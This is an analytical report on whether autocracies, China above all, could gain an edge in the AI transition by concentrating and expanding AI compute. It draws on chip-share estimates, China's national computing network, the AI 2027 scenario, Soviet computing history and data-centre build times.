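# Do autocracies gain an edge in the AI transition by controlling compute?

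## The argument and the ideas it rests on

One argument about artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics is that autocracies can gather computing power for AI faster than democracies and concentrate more of it on a single effort. The difference may be small today, but on this view it becomes decisive during the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over most of the intellectual work that people do now, including AI research. Democracies would then have to give up some of their safeguards or fall behind. The argument combines claims about chips, governments, how research works and international power, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

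### Compute, and why states can get hold of it

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. Developers use it for training, experiments and inference. Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model, often for months, until its answers are good. Experiments are smaller runs in which researchers test an idea before committing a large training run to it. Inference is the use of a finished model to answer users, and every answer takes some compute.

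The largest share of compute has gone to inference, which means running trained models for users. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a long study of compute policy, cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90% of its workload, and one by Google that inference used 60% of the company's machine learning energy between 2019 and 2021. Those figures are old and describe cloud companies. A frontier project, meaning a company, state programme or other organisation trying to build the most capable models of its day, may divide its chips quite differently.

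The same study gives four reasons why a government that wants to steer AI can control compute more easily than ideas or talent. First, large installations are hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, and a data centre can cover several football fields and needs building permits. Second, whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by cutting its power, and a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another. Third, officials can count chips and look up how many operations a second each one performs. Fourth, a handful of firms dominate the key steps in making the most advanced chips, so a government with influence over those firms has influence over their customers.

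Ideas have none of these properties. Anyone can copy a published paper, and the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Nobody has a good measure of talent (citation counts favour older researchers), and civil liberties limit what a free country may do with its scientists. Scientists can also refuse to cooperate. Protests by Google's employees, for example, led the company to withdraw from Project Maven, a defence contract. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, add that compute is the fastest of AI's inputs to amass, since a data centre is useful as soon as it starts running while a supply of trained researchers takes years to build. They quote the line "No chip, no AI" from researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

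### Regime type is one thing, state capacity another

This report distinguishes autocracies from democracies by whether voters can remove the rulers in free elections and whether courts and a legislature bind those rulers between elections. Both are matters of degree. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data*, assume a continuum from complete freedom to complete state control, and they grant that democracies also censor and watch their citizens to some extent. They classify Russia under Vladimir Putin, Hungary under Viktor Orbán and present-day China as "informational autocracies", which keep control mainly by managing what people know. They concede that China fits the label imperfectly because it has no elections and still uses repression.

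State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it decides. It can't be inferred from regime type, because a ruler whom nobody can stop may still be unable to get things done, as five countries show.

China does combine the two. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that its system can override local opposition, speed up permits and direct capital with a unity of purpose that democracies rarely match. In the United Arab Emirates (UAE), officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first. Russia is also an autocracy and has a long-standing supercomputing programme, but it is not a contender, because the power to direct how chips are used is of little use to a government that has few of them. The United States and China together hosted close to nine-tenths of the world's advanced AI clusters in 2025, and Russia is one of many countries that share the remainder.

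The democracies differ just as much among themselves. On Carnegie's estimates, a large data centre takes about 22 months from approval to running chips in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The two democracies differ by 18 months, nine times the gap between the United States and the UAE. Timelines also vary within the United States, under the same federal constitution, and the American figure reflects places with favourable rules, such as Texas, more than it does California. A contrast between China and Germany is therefore weak evidence about autocracy as such, though it is better evidence if the same contrast holds between China and the United States.

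### The six premises

With these terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Compute largely decides who leads in AI, and states can control it.
2. Autocracies can put a larger share of their compute into one project.
3. Autocracies can add to their compute faster.
4. Once AI systems do AI research, each extra unit of compute adds more progress than it did before.
5. The lead that results lasts, and it turns into power.
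6. Democracies can match this only by giving up their safeguards.

Premise 2 is about concentration, the fraction of a country's national stock that goes to a single frontier project. The national stock is all the AI compute that the country's government or firms can use. High concentration can make up for a smaller stock. Suppose a democracy has 100 units of compute and its best-supplied project gets 20% of them, while an autocracy has 30 units and gives 80% to one project. The autocracy's project then has 24 units, and the democracy's has 20. Premise 3 is about the growth of the national stock. An autocracy with only one of these two advantages might still gain an edge, so the argument could hold if either premise is false, but it is unlikely to hold if both are.

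Premise 4 makes the argument urgent. It concerns automated AI research, in which AI systems do most of the thinking and coding instead of people. Without it, an autocracy with more compute would have an ordinary industrial advantage, which countries have gained and lost many times. Premise 5 adds that with automated research, the advantage would last. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* describes an extreme version, in which the leading country in AI eventually produces more than 99% of global output, but only if growth keeps accelerating for long enough and the leader tries hard to pull away.

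In premise 6, safeguards are the rules that protect people from the state, developers or unsafe AI: consent and legal review, safety testing, and the division of power among several bodies. The argument depends on the word "only" in this premise, because if a democracy can keep up in some other way, it has no dilemma, even if everything else in the argument is true.

### How far compute decides who leads

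The case for the first premise starts with developers' spending on compute. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the compute used to train notable AI models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, or less than a hundredfold over the same period. Most of the remaining growth came from developers using larger and larger clusters. They had reason to use more compute because a model's error falls along a smooth curve, called a "scaling law", as its compute, data and size increase. The law predicts a model's performance on its training task better than it predicts any particular skill.

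Mertens (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tests the rival explanation that the leading companies owe their position to proprietary technique. He attributes 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. He measures the frontier by the highest scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and the compute of frontier models grew roughly 5,000-fold in his data. Technique also matters, with company-specific effects explaining 14–18% of performance differences. Among smaller models, some developers get up to 61 times as much out of a unit of compute as others.

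This supports the premise well, with two reservations. First, a 5,000-fold range presumably reflects mostly the difference between older and newer models, so the result is less informative about two rivals in the same year when one has two or three times as many chips as the other. Second, greater efficiency can offset a smaller number of chips, so a project with three times as many chips as its rival but a third of the skill in using them has no advantage. Compute largely decides who can be at the frontier, but which of several well-supplied projects comes first is more open.

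The other half of the premise, that states can control compute, is easier to establish because they already do. In October 2022 the United States prohibited the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. But foreign governments can also withhold the compute that a ruler wants to direct at home. Qi, in *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back*, gives autocracies an "absolute advantage" in data but finds them weakest in computing power, since most of the AI applications of the major Chinese firms ran on foreign chips. Hosting a data centre does not guarantee control either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a data centre Microsoft builds in Kenya remains largely a foreign operation, and that the host does not automatically control the models developers train there. The same caution applies to the UAE, the site of an OpenAI data centre.

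### The older argument from data

Most writers who credit autocracies with an advantage in AI attribute it to something other than compute. *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, a 2024 essay in The Strategist, argues that regimes that watch their populations buy a lot of facial recognition, and that these contracts give suppliers access to public and private data. It also cites lax enforcement of privacy and copyright law, and the state's ability to direct resources through sovereign wealth funds and state-owned enterprises. The essay's main example is Falcon, a language model from a state-funded institute in the UAE, and it concludes that democracies cannot replicate the Emirati approach. Tim Hwang, in a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, more tentatively lists three possible advantages, none of them compute. He writes that authoritarian states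 may have easier access to data, may be able to coerce people into adopting AI, and may have stronger reasons to invest in it because it helps them control society.

The best-known version of the data argument comes from a 2018 book by the technology investor Kai-Fu Lee, which Karpa and colleagues quote. Lee held that successful AI needs data, computing power and competent engineers. In his view, a developer that already has enough chips and good enough engineers gets ahead mainly by having more data. This is close to the opposite of premise 1, because in the compute argument a country never reaches a point where it has enough compute.

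Karpa and colleagues weigh Lee's point against an older belief that censorship and surveillance are bad for research. One advantage for China is that the state gathers data on a vast scale and can pass it to firms as a kind of subsidy. They cite work by Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman in which access to such data increased the number of commercial AI innovations in China by more than state involvement may have crowded out.

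Autocracies also face several disadvantages. Censorship works like a tax on information. In 2013, Peking University charged $1.50 a month for unlimited use of the domestic internet and $14.50 for the worldwide internet. Surveillance may dull creativity. In psychological experiments, people lost interest in a task when they thought an observer meant to control them, but not when they thought the observer meant to help. The data advantage is also narrower than it looks. For autonomous driving and speech recognition, Chinese researchers often had less data than their American or European colleagues because local officials feared getting into trouble for releasing it.

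Karpa and colleagues' evidence on research output points the same way, though it covers only 2015 to 2019. Most of the world's top twenty institutions by number of AI publications were Chinese, but only one of the top twenty in an index of leading journals was. The researchers say China may lead if progress comes from larger datasets, and the United States may lead if it comes from new ideas. They also say that nobody has comprehensively tested their hypothesis about research quality. The wider literature is inconclusive too. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) cites one study of 132 countries over 37 years that found autocracies generally less innovative, and two others that found no such link.

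Later developments have weakened the original data argument. Footage from street cameras is very useful for training facial-recognition systems but of little use for language models, which learned mostly from text that developers anywhere could collect. The compute argument could hold even if autocracies had no advantage in data.

### The argument from information processing

Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, makes a more general claim, treating democracy and dictatorship as two systems for processing data. Democracy spreads information and decisions over many people and institutions, whereas dictatorship concentrates them in one place. In the twentieth century nobody could process so much information in one place fast enough to decide well, which he argues is one reason the Soviet economy lagged so far behind the American one. AI can process enormous amounts of information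 centrally, and it works better the more it has. The concentration of information that once handicapped autocracies may therefore become their "decisive advantage".

Harari is in effect arguing against a thesis of the economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy runs on exists only as incomplete and often contradictory bits scattered among individuals, and that no single mind could ever have all of it.

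Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, work out what AI does to this thesis in a small model of a firm. A headquarters and two local managers invest effort in the business, and the question is who should own the assets. Let λ, which is at least 1, be the factor by which a manager's effort gains in value when headquarters directs both local assets together. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the fraction of the value of that effort that the manager could realise without headquarters. Ownership determines each side's bargaining position, and with it the reward for effort. Leaving out what is common to both cases, a manager's incentive under central ownership is proportional to λ/6, and under local ownership to 1/6 + α/2. The first is larger when

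λ > 1 + 3α,

and central ownership then yields the greater surplus, since headquarters too has more reason to invest. If managers could realise a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to raise the value of their effort by more than 60% to meet this condition.

Hayek's argument applies when local managers know things they cannot pass on. An asset is then useless to headquarters without the person who understands it, so local ownership always does better. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens this obstacle to central ownership by turning unspoken local knowledge into records and model weights that a firm can move, and by letting headquarters handle far more of them.

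Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that the knowledge may just as well flow outwards. Much of what a franchise knows about marketing and supply sits at headquarters, and AI could make it available to the owner of a single restaurant, who might then do without the franchise. He also doubts the step from a model of a firm to conclusions about command economies, which Harari's claim requires. The Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work?* objects that the knowledge Hayek had in mind "cannot enter into statistics", so even an all-powerful language model might never receive it. Harari has since put more weight on error. According to *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari*, Philosophy Now's review of his later book, he argues that totalitarian systems make damaging mistakes because they lack mechanisms for correcting them, and that AI is itself hard for rulers to control.

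The compute argument does not depend on Harari's claim, because a ruler can send chips to one project without knowing what a billion people know. But he still has to choose the project, which means judging which research idea is about to work and which team is overselling its results. Knowledge of this sort is the kind Hayek described, spread across many people and only partly put into words. A wrong choice does more harm when a larger share of the country's chips goes to one project.

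## How much of a country's compute one project can get

The second premise is that autocracies can put a larger share of their compute into one project. How much this helps them depends on how much compute they have to share out and how well they use it. For the leading frontier project in a country,

effective compute = national stock × concentration × utilisation.

Utilisation is the fraction of installed compute that does useful work. It falls when chips lack power or customers, need repairs, or sit idle between calculations because of poor software. Concentrating compute in one project can offset a smaller stock only up to a point, because no project can get more than 100% of its country's compute. At equal utilisation, a country with a fifth of its rival's compute has to give its largest project five times the share that the rival gives its own to match it. This is impossible if the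 rival's largest project already gets more than 20% of the rival's compute.

### Who has the world's AI chips

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that in 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute, China had 14%, and Google alone had about a quarter. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates from customs records that as of October 2026, 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share seems to be rising. Epoch's annual figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, put it at 60–63% of new compute from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

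Counts by owner look rather different. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Chinese companies with just over 5% of the world total, leaving out smuggled chips. (The unit compares chips by the peak number of 8-bit operations they can do in a second.)

Chip ownership is a poor measure of how much compute one project can get, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips and Google rents out many of its own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead estimates how much compute each developer uses. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are very uncertain, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere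 from 1 to 2.5 million. OpenAI's compute was about 9% of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by then. If three-quarters of that total is in the United States, OpenAI's compute is equal to about 12% of the American total. Epoch has so far covered only American developers, so it has no comparable figure for a Chinese project.

### What China would have to give one project

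China has 14% of world compute and Google has 25%. Assuming Google gives 30% of its compute to frontier development, its project has 7.5% of world compute, and China would have to put 54% of its own compute into a single project to match it. If China's utilisation is only 0.7 times Google's, its compute does the work of 9.8% of the world total rather than 14%, and the share it needs to commit rises to 77%.

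More generally, if China has N units, Google gives the fraction g to frontier development, and r is China's utilisation divided by Google's, then

required concentration = 25g / (N × r).

The answer is sensitive to all three.

| Assumptions | Equal utilisation | China's utilisation 0.7 of Google's |
|---|---|---|
| China has 14 units, Google gives 30% | 54% | 77% |
| China has 10 units, Google gives 30% | 75% | 107% (impossible) |
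| China has 15 units, Google gives 30% | 50% | 71% |
| China has 14 units, Google gives 20% | 36% | 51% |
| China has 14 units, Google gives 40% | 71% | 102% (impossible) |

The 30% figure is probably close. Epoch AI's central estimate for DeepMind equals about 32% of the chips Google owns, although its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave an earlier guess of slightly under half.

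The shares of world compute are harder to compare because they are counted differently. The American 75% and the Chinese 14% are based on where the chips are, while Google's quarter is based on who owns them and includes chips it has placed abroad. Epoch AI's census of large clusters put China's share at 15% in May 2025, but the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in such data as a lower bound because coverage is limited and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the power the chips draw.

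ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, uses the widest definition of China's compute. It includes smuggled chips and the cloud computing that Chinese firms rent abroad, and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. To match OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents, China would need to concentrate 62% of its compute in one project on the central estimate, 36% at the top of the range, and 97% at the bottom.

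Part of that stock is also outside a ruler's control. Chinese firms can rent chips in Malaysia, but Beijing cannot order the data centre there to drop its other customers, and Washington can press the owner to stop serving Chinese firms. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, lists new American controls on remote access to advanced chips among recent restrictions. Smuggled chips are at least inside the country. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total.

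Utilisation is the least certain of these numbers. A second ChinaTalk article under the same title adds up the work that Chinese AI systems do, from chatbots to surveillance, and finds that it needs at least 558,000 H100-equivalents. The article then assumes that 20% of the whole Chinese fleet is operating at any moment, which again gives a fleet of 2.8 million. But the author calls the utilisation figure contested, and his range runs from 10%, which would imply a fleet of 5.6 million, to 30%, which would imply 1.9 million. The agreement between the two articles is therefore weak support for either. The 20% figure also doesn't show how China's utilisation compares with Google's, so the 0.7 in the example remains a guess.

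Low utilisation might even help a ruler who wants to concentrate compute. If four-fifths of the country's chips are idle, he could give one project a great deal of compute without taking any from other users, as long as the idle chips are suitable for a frontier project.

American compute is becoming more concentrated. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. If both rates continued, OpenAI would have more than 14% of the world's compute by the end of 2027. An autocracy with a 14% share would then have less compute than OpenAI, even if it gave every chip to one project. These rates may well not continue, because the world already spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres. But markets can concentrate compute without a government order. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000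 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor.

### A national network for compute

China's government has a more active policy on compute than any democracy. In February 2022 it launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to send data from the crowded eastern provinces to be processed in the west, where land and electricity are cheaper. The project now has eight hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Beijing is also building a national integrated computing network to connect public and private data centres across the country, so that work can move between them.

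Officials say they want the national computing grid to become a public utility. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, sets out three stages. The first is to pool the country's computing resources. He says this is about 70% complete, meaning that a database updated in real time now lists that share of the resources, which falls short of controlling them. In the second stage, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks among selected participants, at first inside companies or between partners. In the third, work would move freely between providers without users knowing where it runs. Gao thinks this could take one or two decades.

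The leadership raised the project's status in October 2026, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines that call for such a network. A week later Xi Jinping visited Ulanqab, one of the hubs in Inner Mongolia. Ginger River Review, a newsletter that translates Chinese policy texts, reports that he praised the region's green computing industry but warned against disorderly expansion and "involution-style" competition, in which rivals exhaust one another through price wars and duplicate investment. In November three government bodies published a roadmap to 2030. It includes clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips, a unified national platform to monitor and schedule computing resources, and facilities on three levels: hubs, regional centres and small sites close to users.

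One can read all this as preparation for concentrating compute. On the day of Xi's visit, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an article by the network scientist Liu Yunjie, who wants to integrate the nation's computing resources "into one immense supercomputer". He argues that because foreign controls keep China short of advanced chips, it should make up for lower quality by using more chips and networking them. He cites Chinese tests in which training a large model across sites 2,000 kilometres apart was 98% as efficient as training it in one place. If that holds at full scale, one project could train on chips in several provinces. But Liu reported the figure himself, and he is the chief scientist of a laboratory that works on such networks.

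The plans suggest that the network will mostly spread compute over many users rather than concentrate it in one project. According to *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026), by the state news agency Xinhua, the national platform already lists more than 2,000 computing products and is connected to over 300 large models. Xinhua mentions uses ranging from model training to self-driving cars, finance and low-altitude aviation, and expects small and medium-sized firms to benefit. The threshold of 10,000 chips is also modest, since OpenAI alone uses the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

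Xi's warning could mean fewer and larger sites, which would help a ruler who later wanted to concentrate compute on one project. It could equally mean that Beijing wants provinces to stop building data centres nobody uses. Either way, a platform that can monitor and schedule most of the country's chips would make it easier to redirect them in an emergency. The United States also has legal powers to direct compute, but it has no such platform. China is therefore gaining the ability to concentrate its compute, though on Gao's timetable it won't fully have that ability for years.

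### How China shares out its chips

China's current allocation of compute looks quite unlike a single national effort. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese industrial policy by an American research institute, cites the inefficient allocation of AI chips to companies as an example of waste. It nevertheless predicts that state support will help Chinese companies compete, and it attributes most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms. Some of this support comes as vouchers for subsidised compute, which are a sensible way to help start-ups but spread compute across more companies.

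In *MIT Technology Review* in March 2025, Caiwei Chen reported that many of the data centres China had rushed to build stood unused, and cited Chinese media estimates that up to 80% of the new computing resources were idle. Local governments and inexperienced investors had built them at the height of the boom, and some developers cared more about cheap land, electricity and loans than about AI. Many sites were in remote places with cheap power, which suits long training runs but not services that have to answer users quickly. These reports predate the latest surge in demand for AI, so the share of idle chips may have fallen since. But more than a year later, Liu still called for better use of computing capacity in western China.

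The idle capacity is harder to pool because it is spread across many sites. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) counts 633 large and very large data centres in China in 2023, though not all of them house AI chips. One of the big AI sites, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and matching what OpenAI uses would take more than twenty such sites. A project can run experiments and answer users from many separate sites, but for the largest training runs it would have to rely on long-distance links of the kind that Liu recommends.

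Beijing's wish to be independent of American chips is a further obstacle. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, describes procurement rules, tax breaks and informal guidance that push state-linked clouds and data centres away from Nvidia. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a Reuters report that regulators have told new data centres with any state funding to use only domestic chips. These policies make it harder to build the best model now. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds the software for Chinese chips unstable and poorly documented, and expects developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. RAND found in 2025 that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware.

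The policy may be wise in the long run, since it guarantees Chinese chipmakers a market. But in the meantime it lowers utilisation and splits the country's compute into pools that a single project cannot easily combine. The government is also using its control over compute for something other than winning the race to the frontier.

Many developers also compete for China's compute. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show", and adds that provinces and cities compete with each other to attract talent and investment. ChinaTalk's estimate of demand includes five major developers, among them ByteDance, Alibaba and Huawei, ten middle-sized ones, and five state or military bodies. It roughly estimates that all of them together need a dedicated training pool of only about 128,000 H100-equivalents, less than 5% of its figure for the national stock.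 The largest American developers also compete with each other, but China divides a much smaller stock among at least as many rivals.

### The pooling scenario in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how China might concentrate its compute in one project. In the scenario, China's leadership decides in mid-2026 that it has fallen dangerously far behind. It merges the country's leading AI developers into a collective under one company, DeepCent, and creates a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. China has about 12% of the world's AI compute. The collective soon uses almost half of that, and more than 80% of China's new chips go to the zone.

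On the scale used above, the collective's half of China's 12 units is 6, less than the 7.5 of Google's assumed project or the 9 or so that OpenAI uses. The share of new chips going to the collective matters more as time goes on. If China's stock doubled and 80% of the new chips went to the collective, its share of China's compute would rise from 50% to 65%. With China still at 12% of the world total, the collective would have 7.8 units, about as many as Google's project. That would require every large Chinese firm to cooperate fully and the American projects to stop raising their own share. Even in the scenario, pooling is not enough, and China resorts to stealing an American model.

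Events in 2026 have differed from the scenario. In documents issued in October and November, Beijing called for a network of many centres serving many users, and Chinese firms continue to compete. The scenario may still be right about the direction, even though its date was wrong. But for now the strongest version of the second premise describes only what China could do, and the arithmetic suggests that doing it would bring China roughly level with one leading American company.

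### Why an autocrat may hold back

An autocrat has to worry about the people he makes powerful. James Quinlivan's *Coup-Proofing* (1999) describes how the rulers of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria protected themselves from their own armies. They gave key posts to relatives and members of their own community, built a second armed force to balance the regular one, and had several security agencies watch each other. These measures split up resources that a single command could use better.

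A project with half of a country's AI compute could become a rival centre of power, especially if its systems took over work for which the ruler now depends on thousands of officials. To prevent this, the ruler could choose a director for loyalty rather than ability, which would likely waste compute, or divide the compute among two or three competing projects. Beijing has been willing to curb large technology companies. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock-market listing of the payments company Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

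The comparison with armies is limited because a data centre has no soldiers and the ruler can switch off its power. A ruler can also fear something else more than a coup. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge describes how Saddam Hussein, under pressure late in the Iran–Iraq War, let selected units train properly and gave their commanders more freedom. Those units then fought much better. Chinese leaders who believed they were about to lose the AI race permanently might accept a similar risk.

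False reporting is another obstacle. The people who could tell the ruler which project deserves the chips usually want the chips themselves, so they have reasons to misreport even what they could put into words. Jeremy Wallace's *Juking the Stats?* (2016) compares the economic growth that Chinese provinces reported with their electricity use, which is harder to fake. The gap widened in years when provincial leaders changed, as one would expect if officials inflated their results to win promotion. Luis Martínez's *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022) uses satellite images of lights at night to estimate that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%.

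Compute figures encourage the same behaviour. Xinhua reports that China's "intelligent computing capacity" rose by 177% in a year to 2,185 EFLOPS, or 2,185 quintillion operations a second, by the end of June 2026. The figure measures what the installed chips could do, and an official whose superiors judge him by capacity has little reason to find out how many of them are working. A model's quality is harder to lie about, because anyone can test the model once it is public. But outsiders couldn't test a model that a state project kept secret, and the concern here is a secret state project with most of the country's chips.

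### The Soviet case

The Soviet Union had every formal power an autocracy would need to direct its country's compute. The state owned the computers and the factories that made them, and no voter, court or private competitor could obstruct it. Soviet computing was still not a success, so power over resources was not enough.

From 1962 the Soviet mathematician Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, promoted a nationwide computer network, later known as OGAS, to manage the planned economy. Benjamin Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016) describes a design with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. Its levels resembled those of China's present network, but its purpose was economic planning.

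The network would have shown Moscow what was really happening in each enterprise, and it would have shifted influence between ministries. The finance ministry and the statistical administration fought over control of it. When the proposal reached the Politburo in October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leadership approved only a much reduced version. Ministries then built separate systems, many of which could not exchange data. Peters blames unregulated competition among officials inside a nominally centralised state. American researchers had connected the first computers of the ARPANET in 1969 with steady government funding and considerable cooperation.

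In the second episode, the leadership did concentrate its resources. By the late 1960s Soviet industry was making many computers that could not run one another's programs. Some were good, and the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow, was among the best in Europe. At the end of the decade the government decided that the Soviet bloc would build a single family of machines compatible with IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The decision was defensible because it ended the incompatibility between designs and gave Soviet users access to a huge library of existing programs. But it drew engineers and money away from the country's own designs and committed the bloc to following IBM several years behind. IBM announced the System/360's successor in 1970, before the first Soviet copies were in use.

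Neither episode proves that China would fail in the same way. The Soviet Union had a weak electronics industry, which would have held it back under any policy, and it had nothing like Alibaba or DeepSeek. China's party leader also has more personal authority than Leonid Brezhnev had in 1970. But the OGAS affair suggests that a ruler without formal opposition can't always direct resources where he likes, because his own ministries may resist him. The IBM decision illustrates the danger of a central choice that nobody is free to ignore, whereas in the United States a company that thought IBM had the wrong design could build a different one.

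The best counterexample, also Soviet, is the atomic bomb. Stalin's government concentrated scientists, uranium and money on building one and tested it in 1949, four years after the Americans. The choice was easy because Hiroshima had shown that a bomb would work, spies had supplied much of an American design, and a test would reveal at once whether the scientists had succeeded. Rulers have less certainty about frontier AI, because developers still disagree about which methods will work next. If an American project publicly achieved something dramatic, Chinese leaders would know what to concentrate on, as Stalin did after Hiroshima, but they would be starting from behind, with perhaps a seventh of the world's chips.

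## Whether autocracies add compute faster

The third premise is that autocracies can add to their compute faster than democracies. A country needs four things to do so: sites with the necessary permits, electricity, money and chips. Plenty of one does little to make up for a shortage of another, so roughly

compute added in a year = the smallest of what the country's sites can hold, its power supply can run, its money can buy and its chip suppliers will deliver.

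A ruler who can clear land in a week still can't add compute faster if the chips don't arrive. Whether autocracies add compute faster therefore depends on which of the four inputs is scarcest and whether a ruler's orders can increase its supply.

### Permits and building time

The most detailed comparison of building times comes from a study by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment. They modelled the finances of an imaginary 100-megawatt data centre, filled with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they project costs, taxes and revenue over twelve years. They assume that a chip initially rents for $10 an hour, that the chips are in paid use 70% of the time, and that the owner replaces them every four years. They calculate each case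 twice, once with the data centre waiting for a grid connection and once with on-site gas turbines or engines powering it until the connection is ready, and average the results.

The comparison assumes the same revenue everywhere, so the countries differ mainly in time to power, the time from approval to the first running chips. This is estimated at about 22 to 24 months in the UAE and the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. For an American site worth roughly $10 billion over its life, a one-year delay costs more than any other obstacle tested.

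| Change to a 100-megawatt American data centre | Loss in life-cycle value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | about $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | about $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

Most of the cost of delay comes from the model's discount rate of 6% a year, at which $10 billion is worth $566 million less if it arrives a year late. The $550 million is therefore the cost to an investor. A country in a race loses more from a delay. The world's compute tripled in 2025, and if that continued, a data centre that opened a year late would add only a third as much to its country's share of the world total.

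But a longer building time lowers the amount of compute a country has, not how fast that compute grows. Suppose two countries start the same projects at the same time and both triple their compute every year, but one takes d years longer to build. At any moment, the slower country has 3⁻ᵈ times as much compute as the faster one. That is 83% as much if it is two months slower, and 19% if it is 18 months slower.

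The model is weak evidence about regime type. It covers nine democracies and one autocracy, the UAE, and leaves out China. The two-month gap between the United States and the UAE is small compared with the spread among the democracies, and it is within the margin of error. For the American estimate, Phillips-Robins and colleagues started with twenty data centres for which Epoch AI had recorded start dates. Those with their own power took 13 months on average, and those on the grid took 25. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because grid queues are lengthening and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. This five-month adjustment is based on judgement and is more than twice the gap between the United States and the UAE. The researchers are even less confident in their estimates for the other nine countries.

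The estimates are probably skewed in favour of democracies because they exclude the early stage of planning and getting permission to use the land, when a government that can ignore residents would presumably save the most time.

Individual projects vary even more in speed than countries do, as three projects in democracies show. In Abilene, Texas, OpenAI's Stargate data centre got its first permit for gas turbines within two weeks of applying, and its first phase was running after 13 to 16 months, depending on the starting point. In Indiana, Amazon and Anthropic had nearly 500 megawatts running within 18 months. Colt, an American company, needed six years from buying the land to open a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai.

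### Electricity

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. In 2000 China generated a third as much power as the United States, and by 2024 it generated nearly two and a half times as much. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that China has more than enough power and land to run every chip it can plausibly make.

A rough calculation supports them. Horinger, Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, draws 170 megawatts, according to Epoch AI, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each of its 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch expects Huawei to make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026. At Horinger's power use per H100-equivalent, those chips would draw about 1.8 gigawatts, less than 0.2% of the electricity China generates.

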